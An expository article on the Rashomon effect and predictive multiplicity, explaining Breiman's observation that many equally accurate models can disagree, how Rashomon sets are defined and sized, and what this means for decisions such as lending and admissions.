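# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity: equally accurate models that disagree

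## Breiman's Rashomon effect and the terms it needs

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that make about equally many errors on the same prediction problem. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named it in *Statistical Modeling*. Suppose a bank has two models that predict whether a borrower will repay, and each correctly predicted the outcome for 80 of the last 100 borrowers. For a new applicant, one model predicts that she will repay and the other that she will default. The bank cannot use accuracy to choose between them, because both models make the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

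Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, documented such a case in 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, but trained one on a single past admissions cycle and the other on two. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks admitted applicants above rejected ones (100 is perfect, 50 is a coin toss), the models scored 86.9 and 87.8 on one set of applications they had not been trained on. Each model also gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, most often in the middle of the scale. Disagreement is easy on a ten-point scale, and a little under half of these differences were a single point.

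### Training and error

A model in this sense is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case, called inputs, variables or features, and returns a prediction. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a simplified example in a comment that the journal printed with Breiman's paper. The inputs are 24 numbers, a cardholder's monthly bills and payments over the past year, and the model predicts whether the cardholder will avoid severe delinquency for the next six months.

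A simple rule for such a task multiplies each of the 24 numbers by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. The weights and the constant are the model's *parameters*, the numbers set during training. The rules produced by all possible parameter values form a *model class*, in this case the linear models. Decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, form another class. So do neural networks of a given design, which stack many weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them.

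*Loss* is a number for how wrong a prediction is. For a quantity such as a salary, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. For a yes-or-no outcome one can count 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error of a model *f* over *n* cases is then the average loss:

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where xᵢ stands for the inputs of case i, yᵢ for its true outcome and L for the loss. Training is a search for parameters that make this average small on a collection of past cases, the training set, and the average over those cases is the *training error*. It flatters the model, since a rule with enough parameters can fit the accidents of the particular cases it learned from. Analysts therefore hold some cases back and compute the same average on them, which gives the *test error*. When data are scarce they repeat the split many times and average the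 results, a procedure called cross-validation.

Test error is an estimate of a model's true error rate. If the true rate is 20% and the test set has 1,000 randomly sampled cases, the measured rate will typically be off by a little more than one percentage point. A gap of half a point between two models may therefore be due to chance.

A *classifier* is a model that predicts a category. Most classifiers first compute a probability and then compare it with a cut-off, the *threshold*. With the threshold at 0.50, a model that gives our applicant a 0.52 chance of repaying approves her, and one that gives her 0.48 rejects her, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.04. Two models that give another applicant 0.95 and 0.75 both approve that applicant, although their probabilities differ by 0.20.

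Training also involves chance. A neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the training cases in random order. The *random seed* is the number that fixes these choices, so another run with the same seed, software and hardware should give the same model. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on the subject, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) give the seed as an example of an arbitrary choice, because the developer usually finds out how it affected the model only after training.

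### Regressions, trees and 100 neural networks

Breiman worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining the statistics department at Berkeley. His paper, subtitled "The Two Cultures", is a polemic against the way most statisticians work. He argued that they begin by assuming a formula for how the data arose, such as a linear equation plus random noise, then estimate its parameters and read them as facts about the world. A small minority, he said, treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman put this minority at 2% of statisticians. Brad Efron of Stanford, in a printed comment on the paper, thought that figure was too low, at least around Stanford.

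Section 8 of the paper contains one of the main arguments against the majority. The Rashomon effect is named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness the same incident and report the same facts in court, but give very different accounts of what happened.

The easiest example is a regression with a choice of variables. An analyst has 30 candidate variables and wants the best linear equation that uses only five. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five. For each of them the analyst finds the best-fitting coefficients and adds up the squared errors, and the custom is to keep the equation with the lowest total. Breiman's point was that many other equations generally come within 1% of that total, and that the same holds for test error. He wrote out three that might lie this close together:

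- y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇
- y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂
- y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

The three equations use fourteen different variables. Only x₈ appears twice, with very different coefficients. An analyst who happened to find the equation with x₁₂ might report x₁₂ as a major influence on the outcome, while an analyst who found either of the others would leave it out. Breiman offered the equations as an illustration and named no data set behind them, so readers have only his word, as an experienced practitioner, that such near-ties are normal.

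Breiman found that when he removed a random 2–3% of the training cases and grew a decision tree again, he could get a tree quite different from the original with almost the same test error. He called this instability. When many models have nearly the same error, a slight change in the data can change which one has the lowest error, and the new best model may have a quite different form.

He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, starting each run from new small random weights. Training changes a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss until it reaches a *minimum*, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss further. Breiman found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, each of which gave a different picture of the data. He described this in two sentences and did not report how often the networks disagreed about a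 particular case.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* and counted the disagreements. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets. The networks in a pool differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, only in dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), or in all three. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the average accuracy of every pool was between 85.7% and 86.8%, and individual networks were typically within half a percentage point of their pool's average. Yet for up to about half of the 10,000 test photographs, at least two networks of near-equal accuracy gave different labels.

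That figure needs careful interpretation because a photograph counts as disputed if just one of as many as 100 networks disagrees with the rest, and networks that each get about one photograph in seven wrong can easily err on different ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the networks classified with about 93% accuracy, the disputed share was typically below 20%. For the three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights, as Breiman had done, generally caused more disagreement than varying the order of the data or dropout.

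### What Breiman concluded, and the averaging remedy

Breiman argued that a model's good fit is not evidence that the data arose in the way the model describes. Two statisticians can fit different kinds of model to the same data, and both models can pass the usual checks yet give different pictures of the process that produced the data. He wrote that conclusions from a fitted model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism."

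Breiman's cautionary example was a study of whether a university paid its female faculty less. The analyst fitted a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination, with little inquiry into whether a linear equation described the salaries. The usual checks would not have helped much. In a simulation with seven input variables, Breiman made the true relationship nonlinear by controlled amounts, and standard tests did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

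David Cox of Oxford, also commenting in the journal, found Breiman's attitude to underlying processes "rather defeatist". Cox thought that fit is not the primary basis for choosing a model, and that a good model also connects to background knowledge and has parameters that are meaningful in the subject. This is a fair answer where such knowledge exists, because it can help choose between models that fit the data equally well. It is less useful to an analyst with 30 candidate variables and no theory about them, which is the situation Breiman described.

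The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a different criticism in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She accepts Breiman's argument against treating models as descriptions of nature, but thinks he overlooked another of its implications. Breiman held that accurate models generally have to be complex, but if a great many different models are accurate, some are likely to be simple. Rudin reports that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most noisy problems with tabular data.

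As a remedy, Breiman mentioned averaging many models instead of choosing one. In bagging, a method he invented, the analyst draws many random samples with replacement from the training set, fits a model to each, and combines their predictions by averaging or voting. He cited work by Arena and colleagues on distinguishing toxic from nontoxic chemicals, in which the standard procedure cut each model from 15 variables to four. The bagged model was more stable than a single four-variable model and significantly more accurate on test data. Breiman called this "one possible fix" and said the problem needed serious attention.

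Later writers have doubted that averaging models fixes much beyond stability. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) that many different averaged models may also fit the data well, in which case averaging only replaces a choice among models with a choice among averages. Alexander D'Amour, in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), compares the situation to causal inference, where the average of several contradictory causal models that are equally compatible with the data is rarely the right answer. He grants that averaging often improves accuracy on ordinary test data, but in his experiments an averaged model could still do worse than its best single member on tests of behaviour that the ordinary test set did not measure.

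### Why so many models fit equally well

Noise is the cause with the most theory behind it. An outcome is noisy when the inputs do not determine it. For example, two borrowers with identical records can fare differently because one of them loses a job. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trace the effect of noise in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Noise makes the loss vary more from one sample of data to the next, so performance on the training set becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases. The analyst notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler model class, where a larger fraction of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. This process depends partly on the analyst's behaviour, but *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) explains that noise also acts directly, by obscuring the differences in error that might distinguish competing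 models.

Finite data make this worse, because more cases would separate some models that now look equally accurate. Ganesh and colleagues therefore treat the shortage of data as a reducible source of ambiguity and the randomness of the outcome as an irreducible one.

Different features can also carry the same information, as in Breiman's example of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. An earlier analysis had picked four of 19 variables as important. When Persi Diaconis and Efron randomly resampled the data 500 times and repeated a similar selection, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of the samples. Breiman found that two variables, numbers 12 and 17, were highly correlated. He trained a random forest, a large collection of trees that vote, on each of them alone, and the error was 14.3% both times. Using both variables together did not improve the forest. Keeping more than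 one of them therefore adds little, and chance variation in the sample can determine which one a selection procedure picks.

The Rashomon effect does not occur in every problem. Rudin and colleagues note that when a complicated rule fixes every label without noise, very few models may come close to the best. But the effect can also occur without noise. Handwritten digits are seldom ambiguous, and almost any method classifies the standard collection well because the classes lie far apart. Rudin expects a weaker effect in problems with settled labels, such as recognising objects in pictures. The CIFAR-10 networks suggest a qualification, because models well short of perfect accuracy can still disagree widely about pictures with undisputed labels.

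### From scientific conclusions to decisions about people

Breiman named the Rashomon effect but did not claim to have discovered it. He quoted a 1989 textbook by Peter McCullagh and John Nelder, who had warned that data "will often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models". These statisticians worried that a researcher would draw the wrong lesson from a regression. Companies were already scoring people at the time, and Hoadley, in his comment, dates Fair, Isaac's credit-scoring business to the 1960s. Section 8 does not discuss what the multiplicity of models means for the person being scored.

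That question drew more attention as models were used for more decisions about individuals. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant, who may have grounds to question whether a denial was fair if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. When equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same case, the conflict is usually called *predictive multiplicity*. About 35% of the papers in the review by Ganesh and colleagues deal with it. The Rashomon effect is common in noisy problems, which include many of those where a prediction can make someone lose money or liberty. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) names predicting reoffending as one of them.

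Whether an arbitrary difference between models affects a person depends on how the score is used. In the admissions study, Lee and colleagues chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw next to each application. The officers read the whole file and could ignore the score. Where the two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. However, the data cannot exclude an effect of a full percentage point, which would be large because only about 4% of these applicants got in. By contrast, if a lender automatically approves every applicant above a fixed threshold, switching models changes the decision for anyone whose two scores fall on opposite sides of it.

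## What a Rashomon set is and what it is not

The *Rashomon set* makes precise which models count as equally good. It contains every model in a chosen class whose error exceeds that of the *baseline model*, the one a developer would normally deploy, by no more than a stated *tolerance*, written ε (epsilon):

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε }

A Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose error is at most ε above that of a baseline model f₀. If the baseline gets 20% of cases wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in F with an error of 21% or less, including any that are more accurate than the baseline. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use this definition and call the set an ε-level set.

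### Class, loss, baseline and data

Models can tie exactly, so a Rashomon set can have conflicting members even when ε is zero. Marx and colleagues show this with 100 cases, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The outcome is positive when exactly one feature is present and negative otherwise. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four classifiers do this, each getting a different combination wrong, so each makes 25 mistakes and any two disagree about 50 of the 100 cases.

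This result depends on the model class. A decision tree that splits on one feature and then the other classifies all 100 cases correctly. If F includes such trees and the best one is the baseline, the baseline error is zero, and the four linear classifiers are outside the Rashomon set for any tolerance below 0.25.

Which models belong to a Rashomon set also depends on the loss used to compare them. Suppose an applicant repaid her loan, and one model had given her a 0.51 chance of repaying while another had given her 0.99. With a threshold of 0.50, both predictions were correct, so the models tie if the loss counts mistakes. Many classifiers are instead trained on log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The first model's log loss is 0.67 and the second's is 0.01. Marx and colleagues warn that researchers who use a smooth substitute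 for the error rate to select models may overestimate or underestimate how many predictions conflict.

Papers also differ in their choice of baseline. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the model with the lowest training loss. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* fixes a reference model in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. This makes the theory simpler, because the reference does not depend on the sample. But a weaker baseline lets more models into the set. If the flowchart's error is 24% and the best model's is 18%, a tolerance of one percentage point allows errors up to 25% with the flowchart as the baseline, but only up to 19% with the best model.

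Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, use ε for the total loss a model may have, so their ε is not comparable with the extra loss in the formula above. Ganesh and colleagues drop the baseline and compare models in pairs. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a stated amount on every performance measure the developer cares about, which may include more than accuracy. This version is more general, but it does not always define a single set, as a fixed baseline does. For example, with a tolerance of one percentage point, a model with 81% accuracy can share a set with a model at 80% or with one at 82%, but the models at 80% and 82% cannot share a set with each other.

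Defining a Rashomon set also requires choosing which cases to compute the error on. Marx and colleagues use the training data. They consider this reasonable for simple classes such as linear classifiers, whose training error is usually close to their test error. Training error can make more flexible models look more accurate than they are, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recommends using cases held back from training instead.

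A Rashomon set also depends on whose cases are counted. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, study organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. Suppose three hospitals of equal size compare two models, which are equally accurate at two of the hospitals but differ by six points at the third. The average difference is two points, so with a tolerance of two points the models belong to the same global set. They do not belong to the same set for the third hospital, whose patients may have good reason to prefer one of them. Heilmann and colleagues also define an intermediate version, in which the models must be similar for a stated share of the participants.

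### Choosing the tolerance

A small gap in measured error may be due to chance, so a model that looks slightly worse may perform better in deployment. Marx and colleagues therefore recommend an ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best.

To find such a value, Hsu and Calmon suggest computing a confidence interval around the lowest measured loss, for example by recomputing the loss on many random resamples of the test cases, and using the upper end as the limit. If the best model gets 20% of 1,000 test cases wrong, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 percentage points above 20%. With 100,000 test cases, it extends only about 0.25 points. The tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, so a model can drop out of the Rashomon set only because the bank has collected more data.

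This method can admit too many models, because the interval measures the uncertainty in one model's accuracy, while membership depends on the difference between two models. When both are tested on the same cases, the mistakes they share cancel out. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 1,000 cases, and the baseline is right on about 30 of these and its rival on about 10. The rival is then about two percentage points less accurate, which is within the 2.5-point tolerance, but a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would be very unlikely if the models were really equally accurate.

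*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares the classifiers in sets of 50 medical-image models with the most accurate one in each set. It finds the smallest drop in accuracy at which a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the true error rates are equal. In one set, which classified breast ultrasound images, measured accuracy varied by up to 16%, and the test still found no significant difference. This doesn't show that the models are equally accurate. When test data are scarce, the procedure will admit models that are much worse than the most accurate one.

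The tolerance can also depend on what the set is for. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses the members as a committee to help decide which new cases to label. In one experiment, the members' average test accuracy rose until ε reached 0.016 and then fell, so the paper recommends 0.016 there. A value chosen for this purpose is little help in judging which models a lender could defend. Marx and colleagues compute their results for every possible tolerance, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on a particular value.

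### The true set and the models that someone has found

What matters most is a model's error over the whole population it will serve, which nobody can measure. Semenova and colleagues call the set defined by this error the *true* Rashomon set, and the set computed from a sample the *empirical* Rashomon set. Because samples vary by chance, the empirical set can leave out models that belong to the true set and include others that don't.

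*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* allows for bad luck by enlarging the tolerance:

ε′ = ε + 2B × √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

B is the largest possible difference between a model's loss and the reference model's loss on a single case. If the loss counts mistakes, B is 1. δ is the acceptable probability of failure. An analyst may want to know the range of risk scores that good models could give a particular person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the range over the enlarged empirical set covers the range over the true set.

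With δ at 5%, the formula for this guarantee adds 8.6 percentage points to the tolerance for 1,000 cases and about 0.9 for 100,000. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici acknowledge that similar bounds in their paper are too wide to be practical, and they use resampling for their data analysis. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proves that an empirical set with a larger tolerance has more members than the true set, except with a probability that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

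Both results assume that the analyst can search the entire empirical set. This is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers usually train some number of models and keep those that pass. Hsu and Calmon call such a collection a *Rashomon subset*. Other papers, including *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* and the one by Heilmann and colleagues, call it the empirical Rashomon set, so that term can mean either every model that passes on the data or only the passing models that someone trained. If 50 models in a subset all approve an applicant, an undiscovered model in the full set may still reject her, so Hsu and Calmon treat measurements on a subset as underestimates.

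### When two members count as one

To say how many models a set contains, one has to decide when two models are different. The strictest rule compares their parameters. Consider a network with one layer of 10 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a nonlinear step g and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight, and the network adds up the ten results:

f(x) = c + v₁g(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v₁₀g(w₁₀·x + b₁₀)

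Swapping two units, along with all their weights, changes the order of two terms in the sum but not the total. Ten units can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If no two units are identical, each order gives a different list of parameters, but all of these lists produce the same output for every possible input. Counting parameter settings would therefore count one function as 3,628,800 models.

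The alternative is to count functions. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set this way, though they sometimes measure its volume in parameter space because that is easier to calculate. For the 10-unit network, the repeated copies do not distort the *Rashomon ratio*, the fraction of the model class that lies in the Rashomon set, because almost every network in the class has the same number of copies and that number cancels. The copies would, however, inflate a count of how many different solutions exist.

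A coarser rule treats two models as the same if they give the same predictions on a particular sample. Semenova and colleagues use it for a variant of the ratio that counts patterns of predictions. In the example with 100 cases, the best linear classifiers have infinitely many parameter settings, because one can move a dividing line slightly without any case changing sides, but these classifiers produce only four patterns of predictions.

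For the people in the sample, the pattern of predictions is what matters, because it contains every decision the models would make about them. But two models with the same pattern can disagree about the next applicant. They can also reach the same answers from different features, as Marx and colleagues illustrate with two classifiers that make identical predictions on the training data. Counting patterns therefore misses *underspecification*, which occurs when a training procedure and its tests don't determine how a model behaves in conditions the tests don't cover.

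### Posterior distributions and variance

Bayesian statistics also considers many models at once. A *posterior distribution* assigns each model a probability based on the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. A Rashomon set has no such weights, because a model is either in it or not. Marx and colleagues point out that a sample from the posterior would not contain every competing model, so counting conflicts only within that sample could miss some.

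Ganesh and colleagues compare predictive uncertainty and multiplicity by defining both as the entropy of an average prediction for a case. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is (0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin). For predictive uncertainty, the average runs over all models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For multiplicity, it runs over the Rashomon set only. Suppose models A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B both give an applicant a 0.9 chance of repaying, C gives her 0.2, and C is too inaccurate to be in the Rashomon set. The average over all three models is 0.76, so the predictive uncertainty is 0.80 bits. The average without C is 0.9, so the multiplicity is 0.47 bits.

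The example also shows a weakness in this measure of multiplicity. A and B agree exactly, so choosing between them makes no difference to the applicant, but the result is still 0.47 bits because repayment itself is uncertain. Hsu and Calmon require any measure of multiplicity to take its lowest value exactly when all the models give the same score, and this one fails that requirement. Ganesh and colleagues use it only temporarily, to make the comparison.

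*Variance*, in the standard breakdown of prediction error, measures how much a prediction changes when the same method learns from different samples of data. It is closer to what Breiman called instability. Ganesh and colleagues argue that multiplicity covers more, because a developer could also have cleaned the data differently or used another kind of model. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) study variance by retraining one kind of model on many resampled training sets and estimating how often two of the resulting models agree about a case, which they call self-consistency. They do not require each model to perform within a set tolerance of a baseline.

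### Data that could have come out differently

A Rashomon set is normally defined for one fixed data set. *Dataset multiplicity* arises when several versions of the data are plausible, for instance because social bias may have distorted the recorded outcomes. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) studies a version of it that can occur even when the records are accurate. A lender wants to know each applicant's probability of repaying, but the data show only whether each past borrower repaid. If a borrower had an 80% chance of repaying but defaulted, the model learns from the default. If the same borrowers had lived through the same years again, some outcomes would have been different, and the same training procedure would have produced a different model.

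George and colleagues illustrate this with ten points in a plane. Five have an 80% chance of a positive label and five an 80% chance of a negative one. Three random draws of the labels produce three different linear classifiers, which disagree on four of the ten points. Their training losses also vary substantially, so a Rashomon set built on one of the draws might exclude some of them. George and colleagues still consider all three equally justified, because the same procedure produced them from equally plausible data. In their view, a model's justification depends on how it was obtained, whereas its membership in a Rashomon set depends only on how well it performs.

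For each person, they measure the effect as the variance of the predicted probability across redrawn labels, and they call this variance *regret*. Nobody can give a past borrower the same loan again, so they simulate the redraws. They fit a model, use its predicted probabilities to draw new labels for the same people, refit the model, and repeat. The estimate depends on the first model being roughly right. A model that gave everyone a probability of 0 or 1 would generate the same labels every time, so the estimated regret would be zero however uncertain the outcomes were. With true probabilities, regret tends to be larger for people whose chances are near 50% and for those with few similar cases in the data.

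### Whether multiplicity is more than uncertainty

According to Ganesh and colleagues, multiplicity restricts these older ideas to models that pass the developer's selection criteria and are therefore likely to be deployed. An applicant has little interest in disagreement from a model that no bank would use, but if a model the bank could have used disagrees, her result depends on the bank's choice of model.

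They sort such choices by how much the developer knows about their consequences. A choice is *intentional* if the developer understands and wants its effect, as when a bank picks a simple model so that staff can explain its decisions. It is *conventional* if the developer follows custom or has no alternative, such as by using a popular type of network without checking that it suits the task. It is *arbitrary* if nobody can tell what it does until after training, as with the random seed. Most real choices are a mixture. The distinction helps decide how to handle a disagreement, because a developer can give a reason for an intentional choice but not for a seed. If many companies follow the same convention, they may end up with similar models and reject the same people, even though the Rashomon set contains alternatives.

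One can object that multiplicity is just uncertainty under another name. The formula that Ganesh and colleagues use supports the objection, since it turns uncertainty into multiplicity just by leaving out the less accurate models. If nearly all the posterior probability belongs to accurate models, the two numbers will be almost equal. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* notes that a range computed over a Rashomon set has the same form as a *profile likelihood interval* in classical statistics, which is the range of values that a quantity takes across all models that fit nearly as well as the best one. And if a researcher trains 100 networks from different seeds, finds that all of them are accurate enough to belong to the Rashomon set, and reports how much their predictions vary, the calculation is the same as using those networks to estimate uncertainty.

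The objection is weaker against claims about whether an alternative exists. The truth of "Some model within one point of the baseline would approve this applicant" doesn't depend on any probabilities over models, and the claim can hold even if the average prediction is confidently negative. Ganesh and colleagues recommend measures of uncertainty when the outcome is simply noisy. They also recommend them when compute is limited, because a trained model that misses the tolerance can't be used to study multiplicity but can still help estimate uncertainty. They prefer multiplicity for examining how particular development choices affect the result.

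Cooper and colleagues have a different complaint, that model multiplicity "ultimately relocates the arbitrariness we describe to model selection". A bank might train one model once, with the default settings, and deploy it without comparing it with an equally accurate rival. Any arbitrariness in the result would then come from the seed and from which borrowers happened to be in the data. Describing the model as a choice from a set suggests a decision that no one made. The complaint is fair for this bank, but less so for one that trained 20 models and kept one.

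The definition of a Rashomon set also admits models that training would almost never produce, and some that no developer would deploy. George and colleagues observe that when the model class is flexible enough, it is often trivial to build a model that matches the baseline for everyone except one person. With 1,000 cases, reversing one prediction raises the error by at most 0.001, so any larger tolerance admits such a model for each of the 1,000 people, and every decision would count as contestable. The claim that a Rashomon set contains only deployable models therefore holds only if the model class is restricted or models must meet requirements beyond accuracy. If 40 of 100 ordinary retrained models would approve a rejected applicant, that is much better evidence that her rejection was arbitrary than a single model built to make an exception for her.

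## How large a Rashomon set is

A Rashomon set may hold a handful of models or billions, and Semenova and colleagues measure its size in three ways. The *Rashomon volume* is the amount of the model class that the set occupies. If the class is finite and every model counts equally, the volume is the number of models in the set. If the models have continuous parameters, it is a length, an area or a volume in the space of parameters. The *Rashomon ratio* divides this by the volume of the whole class:

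Rashomon ratio = volume of R(ε) / volume of F

The ratio is therefore the probability that a model drawn at random from the class belongs to the set.

The *pattern Rashomon ratio* counts models with identical predictions once. It is the number of different prediction patterns that models in the set produce on the data, divided by the number that the whole class can produce. In the example from Marx and colleagues with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, linear classifiers can produce 14 patterns. Four of these reach the lowest possible error, so with a tolerance of zero the pattern ratio is 4/14, or about 29%.

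A Rashomon set can contain a great many patterns and still have a tiny pattern ratio. If a model class is flexible enough to produce every possible pattern of predictions on 100 cases with different inputs, its best model makes no mistakes, so a tolerance of 5% admits every pattern with five mistakes or fewer. About 79 million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns qualify, which gives a ratio of about 6 × 10⁻²³. Semenova and colleagues prove that the pattern ratio approaches a limit of this kind as the model class grows. The limit depends only on the number of cases and the tolerance, so we can learn nothing about the data from the pattern ratio of a very flexible class.

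### An exact formula for least squares

Least-squares regression is a rare case in which the volume has a simple formula. Suppose there are two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an outcome that also has mean 0. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Let a and b be the amounts by which its two coefficients differ from those of the best-fitting model. Its predictions then differ from the best model's by ax₁ + bx₂, and

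error(f) = error(best model) + average of (ax₁ + bx₂)²

Expanding the square would normally also give a term for the correlation between ax₁ + bx₂ and the best model's mistakes. That term is zero here. If the mistakes were correlated with a feature, changing its coefficient would reduce the error, and the model would not be the best one. Since x₁² and x₂² both average 1 and x₁x₂ averages ρ, the Rashomon set contains exactly the models with

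a² + 2ρab + b² ≤ ε

This is an ellipse centred on the best model. Its half-axes are √(ε/(1+ρ)) and √(ε/(1−ρ)), so

area = πε / √(1 − ρ²)

With uncorrelated features, the set is a circle of area πε. With a correlation of 0.99, it is an ellipse about seven times as large, because the area is divided by √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.141. The ellipse is long in the direction in which one coefficient rises while the other falls. If ε is 0.01, an analyst can raise one coefficient by 0.7 and lower the other by the same amount without leaving the set. With uncorrelated features, the limit is 0.07. Correlated features are thus one reason for Breiman's observation that regressions with very different coefficients can fit almost equally well.

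For p features the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with volume

V = (πε)^(p/2) / (Γ(p/2 + 1) × √det G)

where G is the matrix of average products of pairs of features, det is its determinant, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Semenova and colleagues, who write θ for the tolerance, prove a more general version for ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients.

The outcomes determine where the ellipsoid lies, but its volume depends only on the features and the tolerance. Replacing every outcome with a random number would make the best model useless but leave the volume unchanged. Semenova and colleagues point out that for other methods the volume generally does depend on the outcomes. Even for regression, it is independent of them only when the tolerance is a fixed number. In their regression experiments, they set the tolerance at 10% of the best model's error, so noisier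 outcomes would give a larger tolerance and a larger set.

### Units and the reference measure

The volume also depends on the units of the features. If one feature is income, switching from thousands of dollars to dollars divides its coefficient by 1,000, which makes the volume 1,000 times smaller without changing any model's predictions. Giving every feature a variance of 1, as above, avoids this problem, but that scaling is only a convention.

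Dividing by the volume of the class corrects for a change of units if the analyst also converts the limits of the class, but not if the class is defined as "all coefficients between −10 and 10" in whatever units are in use. The ratio also depends on the choice of parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and the good models are those with w below 0.1. The Rashomon ratio is 10%. If another analyst describes the same models by u = w², the good ones have u below 0.01, and the ratio is 1%.

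Two analysts can get different sizes for the same Rashomon set without either making a mistake, because a volume or ratio depends on a *reference measure*, a rule for how much weight each part of the model class receives. The number means little unless the analyst states that rule. In their general definition, Semenova and colleagues use a prior distribution over the models. When they calculate in parameter space, they assume that models with similar parameters are also similar functions, and they warn that the volume can be misleading otherwise. For example, they describe a model with separate coefficients for age in years and age in days. A change in one coefficient can cancel any increase in the other, so the formula gives an infinite volume, although the second coefficient adds no new functions. The pattern ratio avoids this problem, but it depends on which cases are in the sample.

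### Whether a large set contains a simple model

Semenova and colleagues wanted to know the size of the Rashomon set because they think a large one makes it likely that some simple model is accurate. An analyst who knew the size could judge whether a simple model is worth looking for before starting the search, which can be computationally hard. They compare a complex class of models, F₂, with a simple class, F₁, inside it. For example, F₂ could contain all linear models and F₁ only scoring systems, which have a few whole-number coefficients.

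Their first theorem assumes that the true Rashomon set of F₂ contains at least one model from F₁. The simple model with the lowest training error then probably has a training error close to the lowest true error in F₂. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, F₁ has 526 models, the lowest true error in F₂ is 18% and the tolerance is one percentage point. With 99.5% probability, the lowest training error in F₁ is between about 15.5% and 20.6%. The range is fairly narrow because the analyst has few chances to overfit with only 526 models to choose from.

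Assuming that F₁ is drawn at random from F₂ connects this with the size of the set. If F₂ has 100,000 models and the ratio is 1%, 1,000 of them are good. The chance that 526 random draws miss all of these is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. With a similar allowance for unrepresentative data, the guarantee holds with 99% probability. A ratio of 5% requires 104 draws, and a ratio of 0.1% requires 5,156.

Semenova and colleagues call the random draw artificial, because nobody chooses a simple class this way. The draw represents the assumption that simple models are spread fairly evenly through the complex class. If they are all clustered among inaccurate models, even a large Rashomon set will contain none of them.

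Another theorem replaces the random draw with two assumptions. The simple class must cover the complex one, so that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it. The loss must also be smooth, meaning a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly. A large enough Rashomon set then contains many separate groups of similar models, each with a simple model in it.

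The cover condition is plausible in some cases. A function with ten constant levels can approximate any score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, though it may be hard to read because the regions on which it is constant can have complicated shapes. The smoothness condition is more restrictive. It rules out measuring error by counting mistakes when the model compares a score with a threshold, because a tiny change in the score can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

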